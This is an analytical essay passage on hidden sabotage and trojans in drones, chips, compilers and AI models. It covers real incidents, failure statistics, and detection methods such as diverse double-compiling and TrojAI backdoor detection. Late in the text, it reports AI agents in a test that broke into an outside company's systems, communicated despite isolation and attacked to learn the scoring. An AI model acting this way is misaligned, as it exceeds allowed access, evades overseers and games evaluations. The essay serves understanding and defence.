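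The reverse accusation is that Ukraine puts malicious code into its own drones to harm whoever captures them. Russian soldiers collect crashed FPV drones and reuse them. Some are said to damage the USB port of a computer they are plugged into, refuse new firmware, or let the Ukrainians take over the drone and find its new operator. *Forbes* treated this as a clever Ukrainian tactic, and other outlets repeated the story.

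All these reports seem to go back to Russian complaints. Euromaidan Press, relaying the *Forbes* article, traces the evidence to a video in a Reddit post, and Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* says the video appears to come from Russian sources. dev.ua quotes the Telegram channel of a project that trains Russian drone pilots, which wrote of "several worm-infected birds" at the front. Such a project would want its readers to handle captured drones carefully. Ukraine would benefit from the rumour even if it were false, since a Russian technician who believes it may leave the drones where they fell.

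Some parts of the claim are also more likely than others. Making a device reject new firmware is fairly easy, and many commercial products do it. To reveal an operator's position, the drone would have to determine that position and transmit it, and many cheap FPV drones have no satellite receiver. Some Ukrainian drones probably do carry something to hinder their captors, but a video is not enough evidence for the more spectacular functions.

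Even if the whole account were true, the owner would have planted the code himself, and it would not endanger his own pilots. The mechanism is the same as in latent sabotage, but capture is the trigger and the enemy is the user harmed. The Russians may have a cruder version. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* cites a report by a Telegram channel on explosives disposal that they had wired Starlink satellite terminals on their drones to explosive traps.

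### Two alarms in 2026

In late October 2026, Quantum Systems, a German maker of reconnaissance drones for Germany and Ukraine, discovered intruders in its network. They had put a malicious file on the server that distributes updates for QBase, the company's software for ground control and mission planning. The file reached servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers before security checks caught it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, which relies partly on the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The file may have let the intruders send instructions to infected installations, but it did not reach the aircraft.

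The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution, and the company had to miss an exercise with the army, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*. The company said on 12 November that there was no risk to users, and has since said the fleet is operational. Three German security agencies, including military counterintelligence, are investigating, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems* (2026). Nobody has publicly named a culprit.

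This is the closest known case to latent sabotage of a military drone fleet. The intruders used the update channel, as those at SolarWinds did, and got as far as the customers' computers. But nobody has published what the file was meant to do or whether it contained a trigger. It could have been a tool for spying on flight plans, which would be valuable in itself. The grounding also bears out Vignard's prediction that an army would stop using a whole class of machines while it investigated. The file that prompted the grounding never got into an aircraft.

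The other alarm concerned the K3 Scout, an unmanned boat that the Royal Navy had been buying since March 2026. In a routine check, testers found that the boats' cameras were sending "heartbeat" signals to an internet address in China. These are short, regular messages that show a device is switched on. The navy removed the boats' internet connection. The supplier, Kraken, admitted that its checks on where the parts came from had failed, according to TechRadar's *UK Navy forced to strip out internet connectivity from drones*.

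An opposition politician said that the cameras had recorded special forces, but the defence ministry found no evidence that anyone had compromised its data. Many ordinary internet cameras contact their manufacturer in this way, so the signals may not have been part of a plot. An enemy might still have been able to use the connection to send something back to the cameras. The case is very weak evidence of sabotage because nobody has found a trigger or a payload.

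Saboteurs also have simpler methods, such as arson, that require no knowledge of a vehicle's software. According to RBC-Ukraine, Estonia says that Russian intelligence arranged the August 2026 arson attack at Milrem Robotics, which supplies unmanned ground vehicles to Ukraine, but Estonia has not published its evidence.

### The Syrian radar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences did not stop them. The claim that a kill switch had turned off the radar spread largely through Sally Adee's article *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in May 2008. Adee reported it as speculation by bloggers, who supposed that commercial chips in the radar contained a hidden entry point and that somebody had sent a code to shut them down.

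The article also quoted an anonymous American defence contractor, who said that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors and that French defence firms had used these chips. He did not say that the chips were in a Syrian radar. Later retellings tended to combine the two stories, which made it look as if an insider had confirmed the speculation. Syria's air defences were also largely Soviet and Russian, so a rumour about chips in French equipment does not obviously apply to them.

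No one has produced a chip from the radar or a named witness to the supposed shutdown. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 without confirming a kill switch. Electronic jamming, a live intrusion into the air-defence network and a poorly prepared defence are all consistent with the little that is publicly known. The kill-switch story is possible, but it provides almost no evidence that latent sabotage has happened.

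### Why there might be no case to find

None of these cases shows an autonomous weapon failing in combat because of a planted trigger. The Russian complaints about captured drones, if accurate, are the only ones to show this for a remotely piloted drone. A confirmed case would be major news and is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, although a report in a military journal or a local newspaper could have escaped wider attention. Drones fail in large numbers, but accidents and jamming explain most of those failures. A supplier can also leave an owner helpless without any hidden fault, by openly restricting an exported weapon or withholding its updates.

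How strongly the lack of publicly known cases counts against past sabotage depends on how likely an operation is to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation independently has a one in five chance of exposure. The chance of hearing nothing would then be 80% with one operation, about 11% with ten, and about one in a thousand with thirty. Under these assumptions, public silence is good evidence against dozens of operations but hardly any evidence against one or two. Independence is also doubtful, because a single intelligence service might run all the operations and keep them equally secret.

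The one-in-five figure may be too high. An attack drone usually destroys itself or crashes where its owner cannot retrieve it, and a pilot who loses the video feed will blame jamming, usually correctly. An owner who does find a planted fault has reasons to keep quiet, since announcing it would tell the enemy which fault he had found and his own soldiers which weapons not to trust. Defence companies try to keep even ordinary breaches out of the news, according to the Financial Times account in Antena 3. The saboteur also has a reason to keep quiet, because he will want to use the same route again.

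The well-documented cases became public for reasons that would often be missing in a war. Stuxnet spread to computers outside Iran, where antivirus companies could study it. The pagers exploded in shops and homes. The trains belonged to a civilian operator, and the hackers were free to describe their findings at conferences, although Newag later sued them. Also, few autonomous weapons have been used in combat, and only for a short time, so until recently there was not much to sabotage. A fault whose trigger has not yet occurred also produces no failure to report.

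## How does sabotage differ from malfunction and from loss of operator control?

Sabotage and malfunction are causes of failure, and loss of operator control is one possible result. An army whose drones stop responding to commands will notice at once but may need months to find the cause. Jamming and live hijacking can also leave operators unable to direct or stop a drone, even if nobody tampered with it beforehand.

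Sabotage doesn't have to cause a loss of operator control. For example, sabotaged drones could stop reporting missile launchers after receiving a radio signal but still go wherever their operators send them.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses "control" more broadly. He calls any failure of an autonomous system a "loss of effective control", meaning that the system no longer does what its operator intended. By that definition, drones that overlook launchers are out of control too. For Scharre, effective control requires operators to predict how the system will behave, so that they use it only where it works, and to correct it when it misbehaves. Latent sabotage makes the predictions unreliable, because the owner bases them on a period when the fault was dormant, but operators may still be able to correct the system. The narrower definition, in which losing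 control means that operators cannot direct or stop the weapon, separates unreliable predictions from the inability to correct.

Each cell of this table gives a case, which is real unless marked as invented:

| Cause | The machine stops working | It misjudges or misreports, but operators can still stop it | Operators can no longer direct or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | About 30 US Navy drone boats stall together (2025, apparently a malfunction) | A Patriot battery classes a British aircraft as a missile (2003) | A Fire Scout drone strays towards Washington (2010) |
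| Latent sabotage | Polish trains lock themselves near independent workshops | Drones stop reporting missile launchers (invented) | After a coded signal, a drone ignores orders to return (invented) |
| Jamming or spoofing | Radio noise cuts an FPV drone's video and it crashes (common in Ukraine) | False satellite signals make a drone report the wrong position (invented) | Iran brings down an American RQ-170 (2011, in Iran's disputed account) |
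| Live hijacking | An intruder orders a drone's motors to stop (invented) | An intruder replaces live video with a recording (invented) | Hackers show that they can take over a car's steering and brakes (2015) |

The same intrusion can have worse results in an unmanned system than in a crewed one. In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, Scharre argues that a hacker might ground a modern fighter but would struggle to take control of it while a pilot was in the cockpit. To steal a remotely piloted drone, the hacker would have to replicate its controls. With an autonomous weapon, the hacker would only have to change its general instructions, and the weapon would work out the details itself.

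Human error has no row of its own because it combines with other causes in so many accidents, including the two best-documented ones here.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence systems, which can fire at both aircraft and missiles, shot down two aircraft on their own side and killed three airmen. The official inquiries blamed faults, procedures and mistaken identification rather than sabotage.

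On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when it appeared on a Patriot crew's radar as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at the crew, and they fired. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq had, and the Tornado's descent met them. An encrypted reply from the aircraft to the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query would still have prevented the launch. But the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that the cockpit did not display, most likely in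 the power supply. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a radio relay and knew little about what else was in the air.

If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. US Central Command found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the narrow sense, the crew controlled their weapon throughout.

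The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier. Central Command concluded that two Patriot batteries and a command centre had each mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

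Scharre, drawing partly on correspondence with an Army researcher, gives a different account in which radio interference probably produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An operator then brought his battery to readiness, having forgotten or never known that it was set to fire automatically. The missile may have hit the F/A-18 simply because the jet was nearby. The two accounts conflict on whether the jet ever looked like a missile and whether a person ordered the launch.

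The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents, but it did identify broader problems. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made a robust fix. The Patriot worked largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq its crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

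The Patriot seems more dangerous when its accidents are compared with its engagements than with the number of flights. Two of its eleven engagements in the war (18%) were accidents, but there were only two accidents in those 41,000 flights. The board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army acquired the software. He describes a considerable disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who developed it, which a better organisational culture in the Army could not have overcome. If so, some of the causes were deliberate decisions, including the choice to write those broad criteria into the computer. That doesn't make the result sabotage, because nobody chose the criteria in order to shoot down a Tornado.

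These accidents also happen with newer equipment. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 within hours of its group's first attack on the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* again attributes the accident to a combination of problems, some of them systemic.

### Two drones that stopped answering

On 2 August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost contact with its ground station during a test flight in Maryland. Losing contact is a routine problem, and the helicopter's software should have made it return to base. Instead it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault and grounded its other Fire Scouts, The New York Times reported later that month.

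This fault had some features of latent sabotage, although nobody suggested that anyone had planted it. It had no effect while the radio link worked and appeared only under one condition. An enemy who knew about it could have produced that condition with a jammer.

The loss of an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, is harder to explain. In December 2011 Iran showed it on television, apparently almost intact. American officials blamed a technical fault and said the operators had lost control of it. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's links and then sent it false satellite-navigation signals. As a result, he said, the drone landed in Iran while calculating that it was at its base in Afghanistan.

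The drone's condition makes a fairly gentle landing likely, which is consistent with the engineer's account but does not prove it. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas diverted a small civilian drone with false navigation signals, but military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake. Iran had reason to claim that it could steer American drones, and the United States had reason to deny it. Iran has the aircraft and the United States has whatever data the drone transmitted before the link failed, so neither government can easily check the other's account, and outsiders cannot check either one.

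### Thirty boats that stalled together

In May 2025, the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats in an exercise when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. They were using Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. Crews worked through the night to tow them ashore and finished at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of the article.

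The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its follow-up report included a complaint that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings. Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the failures it had documented were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that test failures were a natural and intentional part of development. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't explain why the boats stopped.

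The word "automatically" suggests that idling was a built-in response to inputs the software could not accept. Idling may be sensible for one boat with a problem, but 30 boats idling together become obstacles for everyone else in the exercise, and in a battle they would be easy targets.

Two months later, in another naval test off California, one drone boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat from a different manufacturer hit it and went over its deck, according to Reuters.

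### A small chance of losing everything

Suppose an army sends 500 identical drones into battle and each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is 500 × 0.05 = 25, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 5. The army will nearly always lose between 15 and 35 drones, and the chance of losing 50 or more is below one in 200,000. A commander can compensate by sending a few dozen extra.

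If the drones also shared a hidden fault with a 1% chance of disabling all 500, expected losses would rise by about 5 (500 × 0.01). The exact increase is 4.75, because about 25 of the 500 would have failed anyway. On average, the shared fault would cause only a fifth as many losses as ordinary failures. But it would raise the standard deviation of losses from about 5 to nearly 48 and give the army a 1% chance of losing every drone. Spare drones of the same type would not help, because they would have the same fault.

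An average gives the five-hundredth lost drone the same weight as the first. If the army can hold its positions with 300 drones, the independent failures will almost never defeat it, and the shared fault accounts for almost all the danger. The army would be slow to learn this from experience. If the shared fault has a 1% chance of appearing in each campaign, the army has an 82% chance of fighting 20 campaigns without seeing it.

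Scharre's point about operational risk centres on how much damage a failing weapon could do before its operators corrected it. That damage depends on the weapon's firepower, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long the correction takes. A HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already expects to find. Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both misidentified radars in the same way, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a wrong target, although it could still hit only one. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had used them all.

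Identical weapons are likely to share the same flaw, so an army also has to add up the damage that all of them could do at once. In the worst case, 500 drones might attack their own side, which would be worse than losing them all. Scharre calls this "mass fratricide" and lists hacking, enemy trickery, unexpected surroundings and ordinary software errors as possible causes. His argument therefore covers shared faults from any cause, including sabotage.

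The closest he comes to a real example involves crewed aircraft. Eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He takes this account from a retired general's remarks on television and says the failure nearly led to the loss of the aircraft.

Scharre contrasts such failures with human error. People in the same situation make different decisions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. His own Patriot example weakens the contrast a little, because soldiers with the same training and equipment do not judge independently. According to Central Command, crews in two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake about one jet, and talking to one another made it worse. His general point still holds, since this error involved three crews and not an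 entire army.

The calculation leaves out timing, which differs between an accidental shared fault and a planted one. Suppose an accidental fault will appear on one random day in ten years. The chance that this day falls within a particular two-week offensive is 14 in 3,650, or about 0.4%. A saboteur who controls the trigger will try to raise that chance to nearly 100%. Even if planted faults are much rarer than accidental ones, they could account for a large share of the risk in the weeks that matter most.

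### Finding out why a fleet failed

If each of the 30 boats had an independent 5% chance of stalling that night, the chance of all of them stalling would be about one in 10³⁹, which rules out independent defects. The cause must have been something that could affect every boat at once, such as a shared bug, a wrong setting sent to all of them, jamming or sabotage. The simultaneous failure is very weak evidence of an enemy, because a bug or a wrong setting could also have produced it.

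A common cause of failure can also be outside the machines. In the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which Scharre also discusses, the tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators because they stood in low-lying areas. A heatwave or a gap in satellite coverage could similarly disable many drones at once.

Investigators have good reason to suspect an ordinary bug first. According to figures Scharre cites, the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lower rates, that would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of which would presumably never cause a serious failure, and a saboteur needs to add only one more.

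Timing may be more revealing than the number of failures. Suppose investigators initially believe that a shared bug is 99 times as likely as sabotage, then learn that the drones failed on the morning of an invasion. If a bug had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing that morning, and a saboteur's fault had an even chance of working then, the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of sabotage. But a battle also exposes drones to conditions they have never met, such as heavy jamming and crowded radio channels. If this raises the bug's chance of appearing that morning to one in ten, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of a bug, and nobody would know which of the two chances to use.

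A suspiciously specific trigger doesn't prove sabotage either. Scharre presents the American fighters' failure at the date line as a mistake that testers missed, though a saboteur who wanted them to fail on their way to a Pacific war could hardly have chosen a better place. Engineers can sometimes see intention in the code itself. Navigation software has an innocent reason to handle longitudes near the date line specially, but it is much harder to think of one for a train's software to check whether the train is near a competitor's workshop. A careful saboteur, though, would write something that looked like an ordinary error.

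Physical evidence may also be scarce. The Tornado inquiry had the flight recorder, the wreckage and testimony from British and American witnesses, but could still only give the most likely explanation for the IFF fault. An army that loses a drone over enemy territory usually has none of these.

Pentagon investigators recently faced the problem of telling sabotage from malfunction in much simpler machines. In late August 2026, freezers failed in at least six shops on American military bases, from California to Rhode Island, and the food spoiled. Fort Huachuca in Arizona said its freezer had gone into defrost mode and heated everything up. Four officials told Reuters the Pentagon was treating the failures as a suspected hack, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon probes commissary freezer failures as possible hack* (2026). The Pentagon's criminal investigators were leading the inquiry,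 and a unit of Cyber Command was also involved.

By the end of October, nobody had publicly confirmed a hack or named a culprit, although the headline of Hindustan Times' *Pentagon probing after hackers messed with freezer temperatures* (2026) presents the hack as fact. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack After Freezers at Six US Military Bases* points out that freezers normally defrost periodically, so entering that mode is not in itself evidence of an attack. Six freezer failures in a few days suggest a common cause, but it isn't publicly known whether the shops used the same equipment. A cyber attack in October raised the temperatures of cooling units in more than 350 businesses in France, which makes a hack in America more plausible, but no official has publicly linked the two.

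Even a confirmed hack does not necessarily mean latent sabotage, because intruders could have reached the controllers over the internet that same week without planting anything in advance.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm in either direction. If an army mistakes sabotage for a bug, it may repair the fault but leave the saboteur with access to the factory or the update server. If it mistakes a bug for sabotage, it may spend months looking for a traitor who does not exist, or retaliate against a country that did nothing. During a crisis, it may have to judge the cause before investigators have recovered any of the drones.

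### Flaws that nobody planted

Malfunction is harder to distinguish from attack in trained models. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that an enemy could exploit much like a planted backdoor. They arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data. For example, if nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to identify cows.

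A similar shortcut could form in a drone. Suppose engineers train its recogniser on 1,000 pictures of tanks, 950 of them taken on grass, and 1,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, 950 of them taken on roads. A model that ignored the vehicles and answered "tank" whenever it saw grass and "civilian vehicle" whenever it saw a road would be right 95% of the time. A real model would probably combine the background with the shape of the vehicle, but tests on similar pictures might not reveal how much it relied on the grass. An enemy who discovered the shortcut could park tanks on concrete to make the drone more likely to mistake them for civilian vehicles.

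The flaw is accidental, but the enemy triggers it on purpose, so the army would suffer an attack without any sabotage. If the army's own tanks happened to drive onto concrete and the drones lost track of them, the same flaw would cause an ordinary malfunction.

An enemy who exploits accidental flaws, like one who uses adversarial examples, is limited to the weaknesses the model happens to have, but he has no accomplice for counterintelligence officers to catch. Reese and colleagues found that some of their methods for detecting planted triggers could also help find accidental flaws. This helps a safety engineer, who wants to remove the flaw whatever its origin, more than an investigator, who needs to know where it came from.

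Even someone with all the training data may be unable to tell whether the fault was sabotage or an accident. A saboteur who helped choose the pictures could produce the grass shortcut using only genuine, correctly labelled photographs. Each picture would pass inspection, and the lopsided selection would look as if someone had photographed whatever was easiest to reach.

AI systems can also exceed their authority without a saboteur or an outside enemy. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had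 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

These agents were not weapons, and OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, so the incident is poor evidence of what a drone's recogniser would do. It is better evidence that operators can lose control of many AI systems at once without anyone planning it. The incident involved 700 of the 1,200 agents, or about 58%, which fits neither half of the fleet calculation. Independent failures would rarely involve so many, and a fault that disabled every unit would have involved them all. Agents that communicate can spread a failure to one another, so an army whose drones communicate cannot assume that its losses will be either scattered or total.

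## Can testing and inspection find a hidden fault before deployment?

An army can look for a hidden fault before deployment by running its drones and watching what they do, or by examining their chips, software and models for something that should not be there. Armies already do a lot of testing, and it is good at finding accidental defects, but it finds a planted fault only if a test happens to include the trigger.

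### What a clean test record proves

If each random test has a probability *q* of producing the trigger, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a trigger that is one particular 32-bit value, *q* is 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Testers would still have a 79% chance of missing it after a billion tests, and would need about 13 billion tests for a 95% chance of finding it. They can run that many simple inputs through a chip on a test bench in an afternoon, but they can't make that many test flights with a drone.

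Suppose instead that the army makes 3,000 test flights without a failure. If the drones failed at random in 0.1% of flights, the chance of 3,000 clean flights would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The army can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. But this reasoning assumes that later flights will resemble the test flights, and a saboteur picks a trigger so that they won't. If the trigger is a radio signal that nobody transmits on the test range, more test flights won't reveal the fault, and the failure rate may be 100% when the enemy transmits the signal.

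Testers can improve their chances by guessing what trigger a saboteur would choose. To look for a date trigger, they can set a drone's clock forward one day at a time through the next ten years, which takes 3,650 tests. A shorter sweep would probably have exposed the Polish train that locked itself every November and December. Triggers that combine conditions are much harder to find. If the fault needs both a certain date and one of 10,000 squares on a map, there are 36.5 million combinations to test. A sweep of dates and places also won't trigger a fault that needs a radio signal the testers don't know about.

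### Comparing a chip with its design

In 2005 the Defense Science Board warned that moving chip factories overseas could expose the Pentagon's most important chips to sabotage. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*, the board was most alarmed that no existing test could detect an altered chip.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a three-year programme called Trusted Integrated Circuits, or TRUST, in late 2007. It aimed to make chips trustworthy even if untrusted people had designed and manufactured them. DARPA's summary, *TRUST*, explains that inspectors would look for any change to a chip, whether or not it looked like a trojan. They would then not have to guess what a saboteur might have added. One way to find changes is to strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the pictures with the design.

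DARPA measured success by the probability of detecting an altered chip and the probability of rejecting a good one. In each one-year phase, the teams had to examine more transistors in less time, with fewer mistakes of both kinds. The University of Southern California won a $13 million contract to supply samples with planted circuits for the teams to test their methods on. The defence company Raytheon received contracts for all three phases, worth about $33 million in total.

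Neither DARPA's summary nor Defense Industry Daily's list of contracts gives the number of planted circuits that the teams found. In 2008 Newswise wrote that the programme could produce a "guaranteed method" of telling whether a chip contained a kill switch. DARPA's own standard was lower, since a test with a detection rate of 95% or even 99% cannot guarantee the result for a particular chip.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. Estimates of the number of chips in an F-35 fighter range from several hundred to more than a thousand. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of good chips, they would have ten false alarms to investigate for every thousand good chips they examined. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, they would flag about a hundred good chips for every altered one they caught. After a few months, they might well stop taking the alarms seriously.

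DARPA invited bids for a successor, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), in September 2010. The agency wanted technology to work out what a chip does from the chip itself, determine "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it, and estimate how long it would last. This would be particularly useful for commercial chips, because buyers seldom have the designs to compare them with. Contracts for IRIS test articles ran until July 2014, but the contract record again includes no results, so "unambiguously" is best read as a goal.

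Comparing a chip with its design can show at most that the two match. If a supplier has hidden a trojan in the design itself, which Villasenor considers the easiest place to hide one, the comparison will not reveal it.

Taking a chip apart destroys it, and the result applies to other chips only if the factory made them all the same way. If the foundry altered every chip in a production run, inspectors can find the change by examining one. If somebody swapped 1% of the chips during delivery, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Inspectors can measure a chip's power use and timing without destroying it, but A2, a chip alteration designed at the University of Michigan, barely affected either.

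### Checking software against its source code

An army that has its drones' source code can ask programmers to read it, but this is slow. At 200 lines an hour, a plausible assumption, one person would need 100,000 hours to read the F-35's 20 million lines, or more than 50 years of work. A drone has far less code, and reviewers can start with the parts that read dates, positions and radio commands, since most triggers depend on them. But a tired reviewer may mistake a well-disguised malicious rule for an ordinary bug.

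It is possible to find a hidden fault without source code, as Dragon Sector's analysis of the Polish trains showed. But the hackers knew there was something to find because the trains would not start, a clue that an inspector doesn't have when examining a drone that works normally.

Reading the source code also doesn't help if somebody has tampered with the build, as happened at SolarWinds. Reproducible builds defend against this. Programmers set up their tools so that the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. This takes some work, because many tools insert the time or a folder name into the program. A second team can then build the program on its own computers and compare the results. A second build of SolarWinds's software from the clean source code would have differed from the update that customers received.

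This comparison fails if both teams use the same corrupted compiler, which is the problem Thompson described. In 2005 the software researcher David A. Wheeler published a remedy called diverse double-compiling. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from elsewhere. The second compiler may be slow and crude, but it must not contain the same hidden alteration.

1. The inspector uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler. It will not match the suspect one bit for bit, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
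2. He then uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is honest, and its maker originally produced it by having it translate its own source code, the result should be identical to it.

Thompson's alteration is not in the source code, and the second compiler has no instructions to add it. The program from step 2 therefore lacks the alteration and will differ from the suspect compiler. Wheeler tried the check on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it detected one that contained a deliberate alteration like Thompson's.

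A difference can also have innocent causes, such as another version of the source code or a different setting, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. A match is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Neither this check nor reproducible builds can detect a rule that a dishonest programmer wrote into the source code. Both require source code that many suppliers refuse to hand over.

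### A contest to find altered AI models

Inspectors of an AI model have neither readable source code nor a design to compare the model with. The most extensive public attempt to inspect models despite this is IARPA's TrojAI programme, a series of contests that began in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained clean and altered models and gave competing teams some of them to practise on. It kept the rest on its own computers and ran the teams' detection programs on them there. Each program scored every model on how suspicious it was.

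The main measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. With an AUC of 0.93, the detector ranks 93 of every 100 such pairs correctly. AUC does not give inspectors a cutoff score for separating clean models from altered ones, so even a detector with a high AUC may produce many false alarms.

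Most of the successful methods belonged to one of two families, weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, the inspector looks at the numbers inside the model without running it. In the toy vehicle recogniser, this would mean noticing a −10 among weights of 4. In a real model, nobody knows in advance what an odd weight looks like, so the teams trained a second program to recognise the signs:

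1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some altered, and label them.
2. Summarise the weights in each layer with statistics such as the smallest, largest and average values and their spread.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell clean from altered models by these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

This works well on small models. Reese and colleagues report that one team's method reached an AUC of 0.99 on models that detect malware and 0.95 on models that process language. It took about ten minutes to get through a whole round of malware detectors. On object detectors, which are much closer to what a drone uses, the same method took 34 hours for a round and reached an AUC of only 0.75.

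Comparing weights across networks is difficult because the units within a layer can be in any order without changing what the network does. The five-hundredth weight in one network may not correspond to the five-hundredth in another. A different team sorted the weights in each block by size before comparing them. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits. Sorting made the results worse on some networks that shared a common ancestor, because their weights were already lined up and sorting discarded useful information about position.

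A hidden fault is much easier to detect when the inspector has the original model that the suspect one was trained from, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. If a supplier had downloaded a recogniser and trained it further, an army could use this method to check whether the supplier's training had introduced anything strange. The method would miss a backdoor that was already in the downloaded version, because it would cancel out in the subtraction.

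In tests that used the same data and type of trigger, weight analysis detected backdoors less accurately in larger models. The researchers explain that a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes to the weights, whereas a small model needs a few larger changes that stand out. They advise some caution about this trend because model designs of different sizes also differ in other ways.

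### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion requires running the model. The inspector tries to construct an input that sets off the fault, without knowing whether there is one. For a model that labels pictures, the basic procedure is as follows:

1. Take some clean pictures of one class, such as trucks, and choose another class, such as tanks.
2. Add a small patch with random colours to all the pictures.
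3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch would have to change to make the model more inclined to answer "tank". (The same mathematics that adjusts weights in training can adjust pixels.)
4. Change the patch slightly in that direction, keep it as small as possible, and repeat many times.
5. Do the same for the other pairs of classes. If a very small patch turns nearly every truck into a tank, and no other pair has anything similar, the model is suspect.

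The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, and a model with 20 classes has 380. In an object detector, the patch may also affect any of a large number of candidate boxes. Older programs took an average of 50 hours to scan one such detector, but the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a program developed by a team led by Purdue University, cut the scan time to a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes, soon drops those that hardly respond, and spends the remaining time on the rest. It correctly classified 94% of 594 object detectors as altered or unaltered, compared with 61% for older methods adapted to the task. About half of the detectors had been altered.

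The best scores that Reese and colleagues list for the two families in several rounds are these:

| What the models did | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Label images (2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Find objects in images (2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Find objects in images, more varied models (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steer a figure around lava (2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
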